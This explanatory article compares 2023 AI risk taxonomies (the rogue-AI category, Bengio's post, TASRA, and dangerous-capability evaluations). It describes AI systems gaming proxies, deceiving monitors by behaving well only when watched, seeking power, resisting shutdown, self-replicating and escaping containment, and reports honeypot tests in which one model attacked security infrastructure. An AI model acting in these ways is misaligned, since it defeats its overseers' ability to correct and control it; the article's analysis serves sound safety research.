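# Rogue AI compared with accountability-based and capability-based risk taxonomies of 2023

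## What rogue AI meant in the 2023 risk lists

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals against human interests and that people cannot steer or stop. In June 2023, rogue AI became one of four categories in a list of catastrophic AI risks. Within the same few weeks, other researchers proposed quite different ways to categorize largely the same risks.

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into types. Researchers create one to notice dangers they might otherwise overlook and to match each danger with a remedy. An analyst can classify the same disaster by its cause, by the people whose actions led to it, or by the abilities of the system involved, and this choice affects whether the next step is a law, an audit or a laboratory test.

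Of four relevant texts published within about a month in 2023, all but the first contain a scheme for sorting risks. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post published on 22 May by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues only that rogue AI is a danger. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published on 24 May, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that could contribute to extreme harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), posted on 12 June, sorts risks by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published on 21 June, contains the four-part list.

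These writers knew at least some of each other's work. Bengio co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Critch and Russell praise Bengio's post as a clear and concise argument about a single misaligned system, but object that such systems are only one source of large-scale risk. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, summarized both Bengio's argument and the proposal for extreme-risk testing in its *AI Safety Newsletter #8* on 30 May.

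### Basic terms

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines both terms by reference to the developer's wishes. In misuse, a user goes against those wishes, for example a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly goes against them, for example by giving its human overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong. (The paper uses "know" very broadly, so a bias the model picked up in training also counts.) This definition of misuse leaves out a developer who builds a destructive system on purpose, a case that matters a good deal for rogue AI.

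Structural risk arises from how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. Shah and colleagues classify a harm as structural if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They put mistakes in a separate category, which includes an AI system burning out a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance.

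An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. In the spring of 2023, such agents were still mostly a prospect. Bengio wrote that the language models of the time had little or no agency, but that a program called Auto-GPT had shown how people could turn them into goal-driven systems.

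### Four categories and their causes

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a general audience and sorted by cause. Each of their categories stands for one kind.

| Category | Kind of cause | Hazards | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Bioterrorism with AI help, deliberate release of uncontrolled agents, propaganda, censorship, surveillance | Biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
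| AI race | Environmental or structural | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, mass unemployment, dependence on AI, selection for selfish traits | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Leaks and thefts of models, too little safety research, suppression of internal warnings | Audits, several layers of defense, information security |
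| Rogue AIs | Internal | Proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking, deception | Technical research on control, an international off-switch, keeping AI out of the riskiest uses |

The last category, rogue AI, covers "systems that pursue goals against our interests". If such a system is also more intelligent than people, and they cannot steer it, they lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this danger unique to AI, while malice, competition and careless organizations come with many high-risk technologies. An oil spill is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup, whereas an AI system with its own goals might copy itself in case someone switched it off. They acknowledge that the mechanisms behind rogue AI are more speculative than those behind the other risks on their list.

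The level of capability required for this category is less settled. The 2023 abstract refers to agents far more intelligent than humans. In Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, the category covers systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks". The newer wording is easier to apply, since a system could be very hard to stop without being smarter than people at everything.

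One of the category's four mechanisms is proxy gaming, in which developers give a system a measurable stand-in for their goal, and the system scores well on the stand-in while failing at the goal itself. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where its boat could hit the same three targets repeatedly. The boat crashed into others, caught fire, and never finished the race, but the AI still scored more points than it could have by following the course.

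Goal drift is a change in a system's goals over time. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the idea that a means can become an end, as money does for some people, and suggest that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might lead a system to value a condition for its own sake if that condition keeps coinciding with success. Power-seeking arises because resources are useful for almost any goal. They use an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote TASRA: a machine sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it no longer exists, so even this errand gives it a reason to preserve itself. Deception would let a system behave well under observation and change course later. An early example is CICERO, which Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy and which learned to hide its plans from supposed allies.

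The mechanisms together form an argument. Proxy gaming and goal drift can each give a system the wrong goal. A wrong goal does limited damage as long as people have the power to intervene, which is why power-seeking is a concern. Monitoring should catch the trouble early, unless the system deceives its monitors. The examples, taken separately, support much less. Nobody lost control of the CoastRunners boat. Another of the paper's examples of proxy gaming is healthcare software that used past spending to measure medical need, and so identified fewer than half of the Black patients who should have received extra care. The harm was serious, but a hospital could have stopped using the software at any time.

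The category also covers more than the popular picture of one machine at war with humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which people gradually hand control to groups of AIs, which begin to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later, when people may no longer be able to take the power back. They also discuss ecosystems of agents that imitate one another and drift toward collective goals nobody chose. The rogue-AI category therefore includes harm from many systems when they come to pursue goals against human interests and people cannot control them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

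This breadth makes the category overlap with others. Ceding control to AI under competitive pressure is also a central theme of the AI race category. People who create rogue AIs on purpose appear under malicious use, where the example is ChaosGPT, an agent whose makers instructed it to destroy humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that one source of risk can worsen another. For example, a company in a race might save money on information security and lose a model to a leak, giving someone with bad intentions access to it. A single disaster can therefore belong to three of the four categories.

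### Bengio's "potentially rogue AI"

Bengio defines a *potentially* rogue AI as an autonomous system whose actions could be catastrophic for much of humanity. In the post, he argues that because brains are biological machines, engineers could in principle build a machine that learns as well as a person. That machine would generally surpass people, because it could run on many computers at once and pool what all its copies learn. Since researchers also already know how to train systems to pursue goals, Bengio concludes that someone could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity. For example, if asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.

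Bengio considers the objection that possible harm may never occur, and that researchers may learn to align such systems well enough. He replies that they have not learned yet, and that a large gap in power can magnify a slight misalignment. He compares this to corporations. Society wants useful goods from them and tells them to maximize profit within the law, but the more powerful ones find loopholes or lobby to change the law. The analogy makes the worry easier to understand but does not show how likely the outcome is, and Bengio says that the severity of the harm from a misalignment remains unknown.

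The post then describes several ways a rogue AI might arise. The fastest is for someone with the skills and means to build one to destroy all or part of humanity. A rogue AI might also result from unintended subgoals. For example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio also points to evolutionary pressure, since companies and armed forces will tend to copy the most powerful designs, which are likely to be the more autonomous ones.

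The important word in Bengio's definition is "could". Hendrycks and colleagues define a rogue AI by the goals it pursues, so a very powerful system with harmless goals is not rogue. Bengio's term also covers a system that never hurts anyone, as long as its goals don't rule out catastrophe. His definition is closer to the thinking behind tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model is able to do before anyone knows what it will do.

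The definitions also differ in how they treat people who want destruction. Bengio's simplest scenario is a terrorist who builds an autonomous system and orders it to kill as many people as it can. The system obeys, so it need not be misaligned with its maker. Hendrycks and colleagues put this case under malicious use, though they still call the machine a rogue AI. Their paper thus uses the phrase for both a kind of system and a kind of cause, so a rogue AI can appear outside the rogue AI category. They also discuss evolutionary pressure mainly under the AI race, while Bengio treats it as a route to rogue AI. The criticism that "rogue AI" leaves out terrorists or competition therefore applies to the category used by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not to Bengio's post.

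### Two earlier schemes

The word "internal" and the idea of sorting by cause both come from an older source, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which sorts AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. Its eight categories combine two timings, before and after deployment, with four causes: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, and "independently", through changes that originate in the system itself.

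In one of the grid's examples, a programmer sabotages a system (on purpose, before deployment). In another, a hacker flips a sign in the objective of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to maximize the number of cases (on purpose, after deployment). Developers leave bugs or badly chosen goals in the code (by mistake), a cosmic ray changes a single bit in the hardware (environment), or a system that keeps improving itself stops following the rules its makers gave it (independently). Yampolskiy mainly argues that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used the grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

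Hendrycks and colleagues cite Yampolskiy for their four kinds of cause but use some of the terms differently. Yampolskiy's "environment" covers cosmic rays and even an AI received in a signal from space, while theirs means competition between companies and between states. The more important change is to "internal," which for Yampolskiy meant self-modification. He classed a goal that designers had specified badly as a mistake, with an external cause. In the 2023 list, a badly specified goal leads to proxy gaming, which is listed under rogue AIs and counts as internal. The list thus places within the AI much of what Yampolskiy attributed to the designer, which takes some attention away from who made the error.

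Critch and Russell criticize Yampolskiy's scheme for a different reason. They call it non-exhaustive, meaning some possible cases fit none of its types, because it presumes that a system's creators share one intention. When many systems with different makers interact, there may be no shared intention. Yampolskiy did note that a group of AIs could be dangerous even if each member was safe, but only in passing, among the dangers of self-improving systems.

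When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, the latter being harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and so helped to bring on the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, so the harm fit neither category.

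The structural perspective considers effects in two directions. AI can change the situation in which people decide. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war could happen without any AI weapons. Existing pressures can also cause what look like plain accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

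The 2023 schemes differ widely in how they treat this structural perspective. Shevlane and colleagues, who include Dafoe, leave structural risks out of scope, arguing that testing a model reveals less about harms that depend so heavily on factors outside it. Critch and Russell cite the 2019 essay in support of the first of their six types, harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues include structural risks from competition in their AI race category.

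### A test for the schemes

Critch and Russell also point out that a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Completeness is not enough, since one could sort every harm by whether it occurs on a prime-numbered day of the month and learn nothing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe caution that a correct label can still draw attention away from the causes that matter most.

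Together these give a test for any concrete case. Where does the case fall in each scheme? What can a reader learn from that placement about its cause, who is responsible or what to do? And what is the reader likely to overlook?

The Uber crash was far too small to be a catastrophe, but it is a useful test of the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. It belongs under organizational risks. An investigator using that category would examine the company's safety decisions as well as the vision software, but might overlook the market pressure on the whole unit, which belongs under the AI race. The crash does not fit the rogue-AI category, because the car was not pursuing any goal against human interests. The list's other three categories make up for that limit.

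## TASRA: sorting risks by who is responsible

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote TASRA because they thought most research on large-scale AI risk had focused on a single misaligned advanced system. They argue that racism, misinformation and election interference make a civilization less able to function and survive. Each can arise when several systems interact, or when people misuse a system that is otherwise aligned.

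Part of this criticism applies to Russell's own earlier work. In 2019, he used one person and one machine as a model of how humanity relates to its machines. In TASRA, he and Critch call that model inadequate because safety requires looking at many scales of organization at once.

TASRA cites Bengio's post for the single-system case, but the post lists several routes to disaster, including deliberate destruction and competition. Such a list may have gaps, and Critch wanted a method that rules them out. When he announced the paper, he said he hoped it would make a good case for "logically exhaustive arguments" about risk, which he thought few people valued outside the online forum LessWrong.

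### What a fault tree guarantees

The method comes from safety engineering. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start with one event they want to prevent and work backward through the faults that could cause it. They join faults with "and" if all of them must happen, and with "or" if any one is enough. For example, an isolated building with two generators and a battery loses power only if all three fail, but any one of several faults can stop a generator.

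In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) trace such methods to the American aerospace and missile programs of the early 1960s. They value these methods partly because several common, nearly harmless events can combine into a disaster, and they think such combinations often threaten safety more than a single rare failure does. Critch and Russell similarly worry that AI systems that are each harmless alone could cause harm together.

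TASRA's tree is simpler than the ones engineers use. It consists of yes-or-no questions, each of which splits the remaining cases in two, so every case must fall under some type. Even an arbitrary scheme, such as sorting risks by whether they occur on prime-numbered days, would cover every case, so full coverage doesn't show that anyone has noticed a particular danger. For example, TASRA's type for well-meant products that do harm includes products nobody has imagined yet, but doesn't describe them.

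Unlike TASRA's tree, an engineering fault tree is not usually exhaustive. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, it includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. But it shows which faults have to combine to cause a failure, a detail that TASRA's tree lacks.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for use by companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of mental tasks). They suspect that fault trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risks, in which technical failures interact with economics and politics. They strongly recommend taxonomies, which can feed into many other techniques, but advise companies not to rely on any single technique.

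Critch and Russell sorted risks by accountability because they wanted the taxonomy to help people find new risks and choose policies that might work against them.

### The five questions

The tree starts with harm that AI technology has caused on the scale of a society. Harm to individuals also counts if it is widespread enough. An analyst then answers up to five questions, stopping at the first "no".

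| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Continue |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Continue |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Continue |
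| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Continue |
| Were they mainly state actors, working on behalf of a government body? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

Diffusion of responsibility covers harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible. In one of the paper's stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people from public data, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and news of the arrests feeds back into its predictions. The paper's larger example is a network of fully automated companies that people can no longer stop.

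Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. One meal with a trace of lead seems harmless to the person eating it, so it takes a regulator to prevent the damage from thousands of such meals. They also want at least one institution to monitor the world's "algorithmic economy" and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. Heavy use of computing power could trigger this oversight. They cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, that companies report computing clusters above a certain size, for example more than 1,000 AI chips. Finally, they call for a new technical discipline to model the social setting in which algorithms operate.

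The "bigger than expected" type covers AI that its creators did not expect to have a major impact. In the first of two stories, a social media company that wants to detect hate speech trains a text generator to produce examples for testing. The generator is inventive, which helps the company build a good detector. Then the generated examples leak onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred start quoting them as "scientifically proven insults".

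In the second story, a chatbot gives advice about personal stress. It does well in a six-month trial, so its makers release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. The bot often advises people to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. When it gives the same advice to a whole group of friends, which never happened in the trial, they take it much more seriously. Groups of friends quit their jobs or drop out of school together, and unemployment rises. The chatbot's makers released it on purpose and misjudged only how people would adopt it, whereas the hate speech got out by accident.

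For this type, Critch and Russell propose professional standards that encourage developers to predict such outcomes, along with two technical measures. The first is to build systems that predict the size of their effects and avoid large ones outside their own field. The second is to make systems take into account how many copies of them are running. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies give the same advice, the park becomes terribly crowded. By 2023, researchers had hardly tried impact controls in the real world and had not applied them to language systems at all.

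In the "worse than expected" type, the creators wanted a large effect on society and thought it would be good. In one story, a company sells software for negotiating treaties and trains it to keep its users engaged. The software learns to settle small disputes, which pleases the officials involved, while making the agreements between their governments ever more complicated. Eventually the governments depend on it to handle foreign affairs. Trade declines, and wars become more frequent. In another story, an email assistant makes its users distrust one another.

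The main remedy here is a way of training AI called an assistance game. The AI system's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it does not know them and has to learn them from what the person does. This gives it a reason to be honest, because deceiving the person would spoil its source of information. Critch and Russell list several limits. Designers can set up the game wrongly, and the technology may change the person's preferences instead of serving them. The game also has only two players, while a system that affects a whole society involves at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and everyone else.

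Willful indifference applies when creators foresee harm and accept it as a side effect of another aim, such as profit. In the paper's story, a company keeps running a lucrative automated testing system after its employees raise concerns. Critch and Russell propose mostly social remedies: industry norms, laws and continual outside examination of how products affect people, comparable to what food and drug companies face. Interpretable AI would also help, since the company survives an audit only because nobody can work out what its system is doing.

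Criminal weaponization covers deliberate harm by people who do not act for a state. Someone might load a delivery drone with explosives, or change the goal of a therapy program so that it causes trauma. Critch and Russell look for ways to release software that criminals cannot easily modify. Suppose developers have a tool that describes pictures in words, and do not want strangers to use it to study individuals. They could add a small program that checks each picture, so that the tool describes only acceptable ones. This is better than retraining the tool without pictures of people, because it might learn to describe people anyway. To stop a hacker from removing the check, the developers would then scramble the combined code so that it behaves as before but is very hard to take apart. Cryptographers have worked out a theoretical foundation for such scrambling, but in 2023 the methods were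 too inefficient for practical use.

For weaponization by states, the same protections might keep AI weapons from governments that lack strong laboratories. Against stronger states, Critch and Russell admit that refusing to design lethal autonomous weapons may seem to be the only thing computer scientists can do. They also propose what they call a long shot, using AI to make war less attractive by helping countries reach agreements or share control of powerful systems. As a first step, they suggest an exercise in which one player can see the goal of a video game, another holds the controller, and an AI learns to suggest useful messages between them. Even a successful AI mediator could raise a fairness problem, because it could broker a deal that looks good to both sides but is likely to turn out badly for one, as happens with every bet.

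### Where a rogue AI lands

TASRA has no type for rogue AI, and its five questions all concern the AI's creators rather than what the AI is trying to do. The closest match is "worse than expected", where Critch and Russell discuss what can go wrong when one person delegates a task to one system. If the system learns only from the user's feedback, it may earn good feedback by tricking the user into thinking it is more helpful than it is. If its training rewards engagement, it may create new problems for the user to make itself more necessary, which they call racketeering. It also has an incentive to keep the user from turning it off. Hendrycks and colleagues cover much the same behavior in their rogue AI category, where they describe it as deception and power-seeking.

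A rogue AI can also fall under any of the other types. For example, a system might copy itself across the internet and resist every attempt to remove it. The same behavior would be classified differently depending on the facts about its creators. If a company built the system and expected only benefits, the case is "worse than expected". If it began as a research prototype that nobody thought important, it is "bigger than expected". It is willful indifference if the company foresaw the danger and went ahead, and weaponization if a terrorist group or an army built it to do harm. If it grew out of components from many developers, no one may be primarily accountable.

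A few weeks before TASRA appeared, scientists and executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Koessler and Schuett note that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. If one of these companies later lost control of a system, its leaders would find it hard to argue that they had expected no substantial risk, and the case might count as willful indifference. They could reply that a general warning about AI is different from expecting a particular product to be dangerous. An analyst who classified the case as rogue AI would not need to decide what the leaders had expected.

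Leaving the AI out as a responsible party makes sense because somebody trained the system, chose its objective and decided to run it. A court can fine a company or send a person to prison, but neither penalty has much effect on software. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, also argue that talk of speculative future risks already lets corporations deflect accountability for damage their systems have done. A company whose product had "gone rogue" would be similarly tempted to blame the product.

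Leaving out the AI's motives also avoids the difficult question of whether an AI can intend anything. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe systems that hide dangerous abilities from their developers. They say one could call this intentional deception, but one can also describe the behavior without attributing intention.

TASRA's drawback is that it groups an adversarial system with ordinary product defects. A careful inspection will usually find bad brakes, but a deceptive system might pass the inspection and behave differently afterward. Someone who sees both as products that turned out worse than expected may rely on the usual remedies, such as asking more users whether they are satisfied, when a deceptive system may have learned to exploit that feedback. Assistance games address this problem, but developers have to build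 them in from the start. TASRA offers little for the period after a system has escaped. The closest proposal is an institution that would check whether people can still shut down the algorithmic economy, and it appears under diffusion of responsibility.

One branch of Critch's earlier work came closer. Critch and Krueger studied AI that could cause human extinction, and used another set of yes-or-no questions to sort the ways developers might release it. Three of their types closely resemble TASRA's first three: no single team is responsible, a team fails to recognize the system's power, or a team fails to recognize its misalignment. A fifth type covers voluntary release by people who are indifferent, malicious or confused, perhaps because an AI has talked them into it.

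The remaining type, involuntary deployment, has no equivalent in TASRA. It covers accidents, thefts, and cases where a running AI system acquires the goal of being released and achieves it without permission. Even this type depends on whether the developers agreed to the release, so the AI is still not an accountable party. But the type does separate developers who lost control of a system from those who chose to release it.

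Without that branch, TASRA handles some cases badly. Suppose a laboratory knows its model is dangerous, locks it away, and loses it anyway. If the laboratory expected no major impact because it never planned a release, the case is "bigger than expected", a type that explicitly includes lab leaks. If the classification depends instead on the damage the laboratory foresaw from an escape, the case is willful indifference, which is unfair to people who took precautions. An investigator couldn't learn from either label whether a thief or the model itself had defeated those precautions.

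Responsibility is also hard to assign when one AI system builds another. Critch and Krueger ask whether system A has brought about a disaster if it builds system B and B causes the disaster, but they leave the question open. An analyst using TASRA could trace B back to the people who made A, or decide that no human group is primarily accountable for B and choose diffusion of responsibility.

Many other researchers treat AI as a cause in its own right. *The AI risk repository* counts the risks in existing frameworks, which attribute 42% of them to AI systems and 38% to human decisions.

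### Whether the types cover everything

The tree logically covers every case that meets the starting condition, provided that each question has an answer. Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group of creators exists, to avoid the gap they found in Yampolskiy's scheme. They describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case the other five types leave gaps.

The hedge succeeds partly by definition, like the "other" box on a form, but it is more useful because it comes with examples, an account of how the harm develops, and its own remedies. It also draws attention to risks from multiple interacting agents, which only 7% of the frameworks in *The AI risk repository* include.

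The first question is about who created the technology, but the accompanying description of diffusion of responsibility covers its creation or use. In the story of the arrest-predicting algorithm, a group of scientists created the algorithm, so the answer would seem to be yes, and the case should move on to one of the later types. Critch and Russell put it under diffusion of responsibility, presumably because the harm comes from what countless employers and police officers do with the algorithm. That is a sensible judgment about accountability, but it doesn't follow from the question as they wrote it.

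Criminal weaponization has a similar problem. In the tree, this type requires creators who intend harm, but the company that designed the delivery drone meant no harm. The tree's description of "bigger than expected" also includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. An analyst can fix this by counting whoever modifies a system as the creator of the modified version. This works for the therapy program with an altered goal, but it is less convincing for a criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot unmodified, since that person has created nothing.

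The starting condition also means that the tree is exhaustive for harms but excludes a dangerous system that has not yet hurt anyone, unless the analyst imagines the harm and works from there. Pownall and Kanayama criticize the paper for a related confusion between risk and harm. Pownall founded AIAAIC, a group that has studied taxonomies of AI risks and harms. The two object that TASRA includes security breaches as a type of harm, when a breach only makes harm possible. The item probably comes from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology diagram that Critch and Russell reproduced to show which harms they consider societal, so the objection does little to weaken the six types.

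### Cases that fit more than one type

Each case should fit only one type if every question has one answer, but people in real organizations disagree and change their minds. The Uber crash of 2018 was too small to count as societal harm, but it illustrates the difficulty. Uber was the accountable group, and it presumably expected self-driving cars to have a major impact. It is less clear whether "the creators" expected a substantial risk, because the engineers who turned off the emergency brake may have known something that the chief executive did not. The crash is "worse than expected" if the executive's beliefs count, and possibly willful indifference if the engineers' do.

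Beliefs also change with time. A company may release a harmful product in good faith, learn about the harm a year later, and keep selling it. The first year's harm is "worse than expected" and the later harm is willful indifference, though the product is the same. Critch and Russell acknowledge some of this overlap when they write that indifferent creators make all the earlier types of harm more likely. Indifference is therefore both a type of its own and a factor that can aggravate the others.

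Hostile users create another kind of overlap. In a footnote, Critch and Russell classify Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hate speech, as "worse than expected" or perhaps criminal weaponization, and add that the problems with Microsoft's later Bing Chat may be similar. The first label applies to a company that misjudged its product, and the second to people who set out to cause harm.

An analyst can remove some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance whose beliefs count and on what date. For the Uber crash, that might mean the engineers' beliefs on the day they turned off the brake. Where several groups contributed to a harm, it may be better to go through the tree once for each group and keep all the answers, even though this gives up the idea that every harm has exactly one type.

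## Extreme-risk evaluation: sorting risks by what a model can do

An analyst using TASRA has to find out what a system's creators expected, whereas Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test what a model can do before releasing it. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which later adopted similar safety policies.

Developers in 2023 tested their models for racial and gender bias, false statements, offensive language and repeating copyrighted text. Very few tests covered the risk of disasters, although 36% of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought it plausible that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war this century.

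Shevlane and colleagues thought it necessary to assess both the model itself and how people use it, but they concentrated on the model. A model that can break into computers may be dangerous even if a company sells it as a shopping assistant. By contrast, a draft of the European Union's AI Act judged risk by use, listing certain applications as high-risk.

### The threshold for extreme harm

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls a risk extreme if the harm would be extremely large even for a widely used system. As a rough guide, this means tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. A risk also qualifies if it would seriously disrupt society or politics, such as by causing a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public debate, or a widespread loss of power by governments and the public. The paper gives no way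 to measure a decline in public debate, which is much harder to quantify than deaths or financial damage.

Harm on this scale is difficult to cause, and even well-funded terrorist groups that want to cause it often fail. A model becomes a concern when it makes such harm easier to cause. Shevlane and colleagues expected this to happen first with the newest and most capable models, which researchers understand less well.

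### Nine dangerous capabilities

| Capability | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find security flaws, write code to exploit them, and avoid detection once inside a network |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, predict their effect on a person, and keep track of what it has to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, even toward false ones, and get people to do things they otherwise would not |
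| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones, for example with usable instructions for a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps, and adapt them to obstacles and unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks, or greatly speed up people who do such work |
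| Situational awareness | Recognize that it is a model, know facts about its developer and servers, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in public use |
| Self-proliferation | Leave its local environment, earn money, buy computing power, and run copies of itself or other AI systems |

Most of these capabilities would help any attacker, whether a person or the model itself, but situational awareness and self-proliferation mainly help a misaligned system. A criminal gains little from a chatbot that can tell a test from real use, while a misaligned system could use this ability to behave well only when its developers are watching. Self-proliferation is less useful to a person, who can run a copy of the model on more computers without it. The division isn't strict, because someone might want a program that spreads by itself, and a misaligned system would need deception and planning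 as much as a human fraudster does.

The list is deliberately incomplete and omits abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the web. Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst danger to come from several capabilities combined. One model doesn't need to have them all, since a user can supply a missing skill, or the model can get help from people it hires online or from another AI system.

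### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful. Researchers need better prompts or extra training to bring out an ability, because a model that fails at a casual request may succeed at a carefully written one. An alignment evaluation measures a model's propensity to use its abilities for harm, which may differ between two models with the same capability score.

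Shevlane and colleagues list five behaviors that alignment evaluations should look for:

- The model pursues long-term goals in the real world that differ from those its developer or user gave it.
- It seeks power.
- It resists being shut down.
- Someone can induce it to collude with other AI systems against human interests.
- It resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

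"Model evaluation for extreme risks" says that alignment evaluations will probably be the hardest to build, because a model may say it doesn't object to being shut down but act differently when it has a real chance to prevent it. Researchers therefore need to observe a model in many settings, including "honeypots", where they deliberately give it a tempting opportunity to misbehave. They could also study the model's internal workings for signs of its goals, or for cases where its answers misreport what it knows.

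In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. Separating the arguments is useful because a mistake in one need not invalidate the other.

### The danger rule

Shevlane and colleagues say developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

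Extreme harm requires a sufficient set of capabilities *and* either misuse *or* misalignment. This logic can be drawn as a small fault tree with an "and", which TASRA's tree lacks. The rule assumes misuse or misalignment, so a developer can't avoid the label by pointing to well-intentioned customers or a good score on an alignment test. Those factors matter when the developer decides about release, for which Shevlane and colleagues want very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

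This rule is cautious and probably sensible, since a developer can't know in advance everyone who will use a model. But it gives a well-behaved model the same label as a hostile one with the same abilities.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of a model whose capabilities are dangerous by either route. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which experts set the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file.

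A criminal could ask a model to break into a hospital's computer systems. A model could also be given an ordinary task by an engineer and break into a neighboring system because that system holds something it needs. Both attacks could use the same flaws and the same code, even though nobody asked for the second one.

OpenAI treats these as two separate pathways to harm that need different protections. To guard against criminals, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into bypassing its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

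Refusals don't help in the engineer's case, because there is no harmful request to refuse. OpenAI tested for this with honeypots, giving the models very hard or impossible tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra's behavior in a simulated environment is only partial evidence of what it would do elsewhere. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

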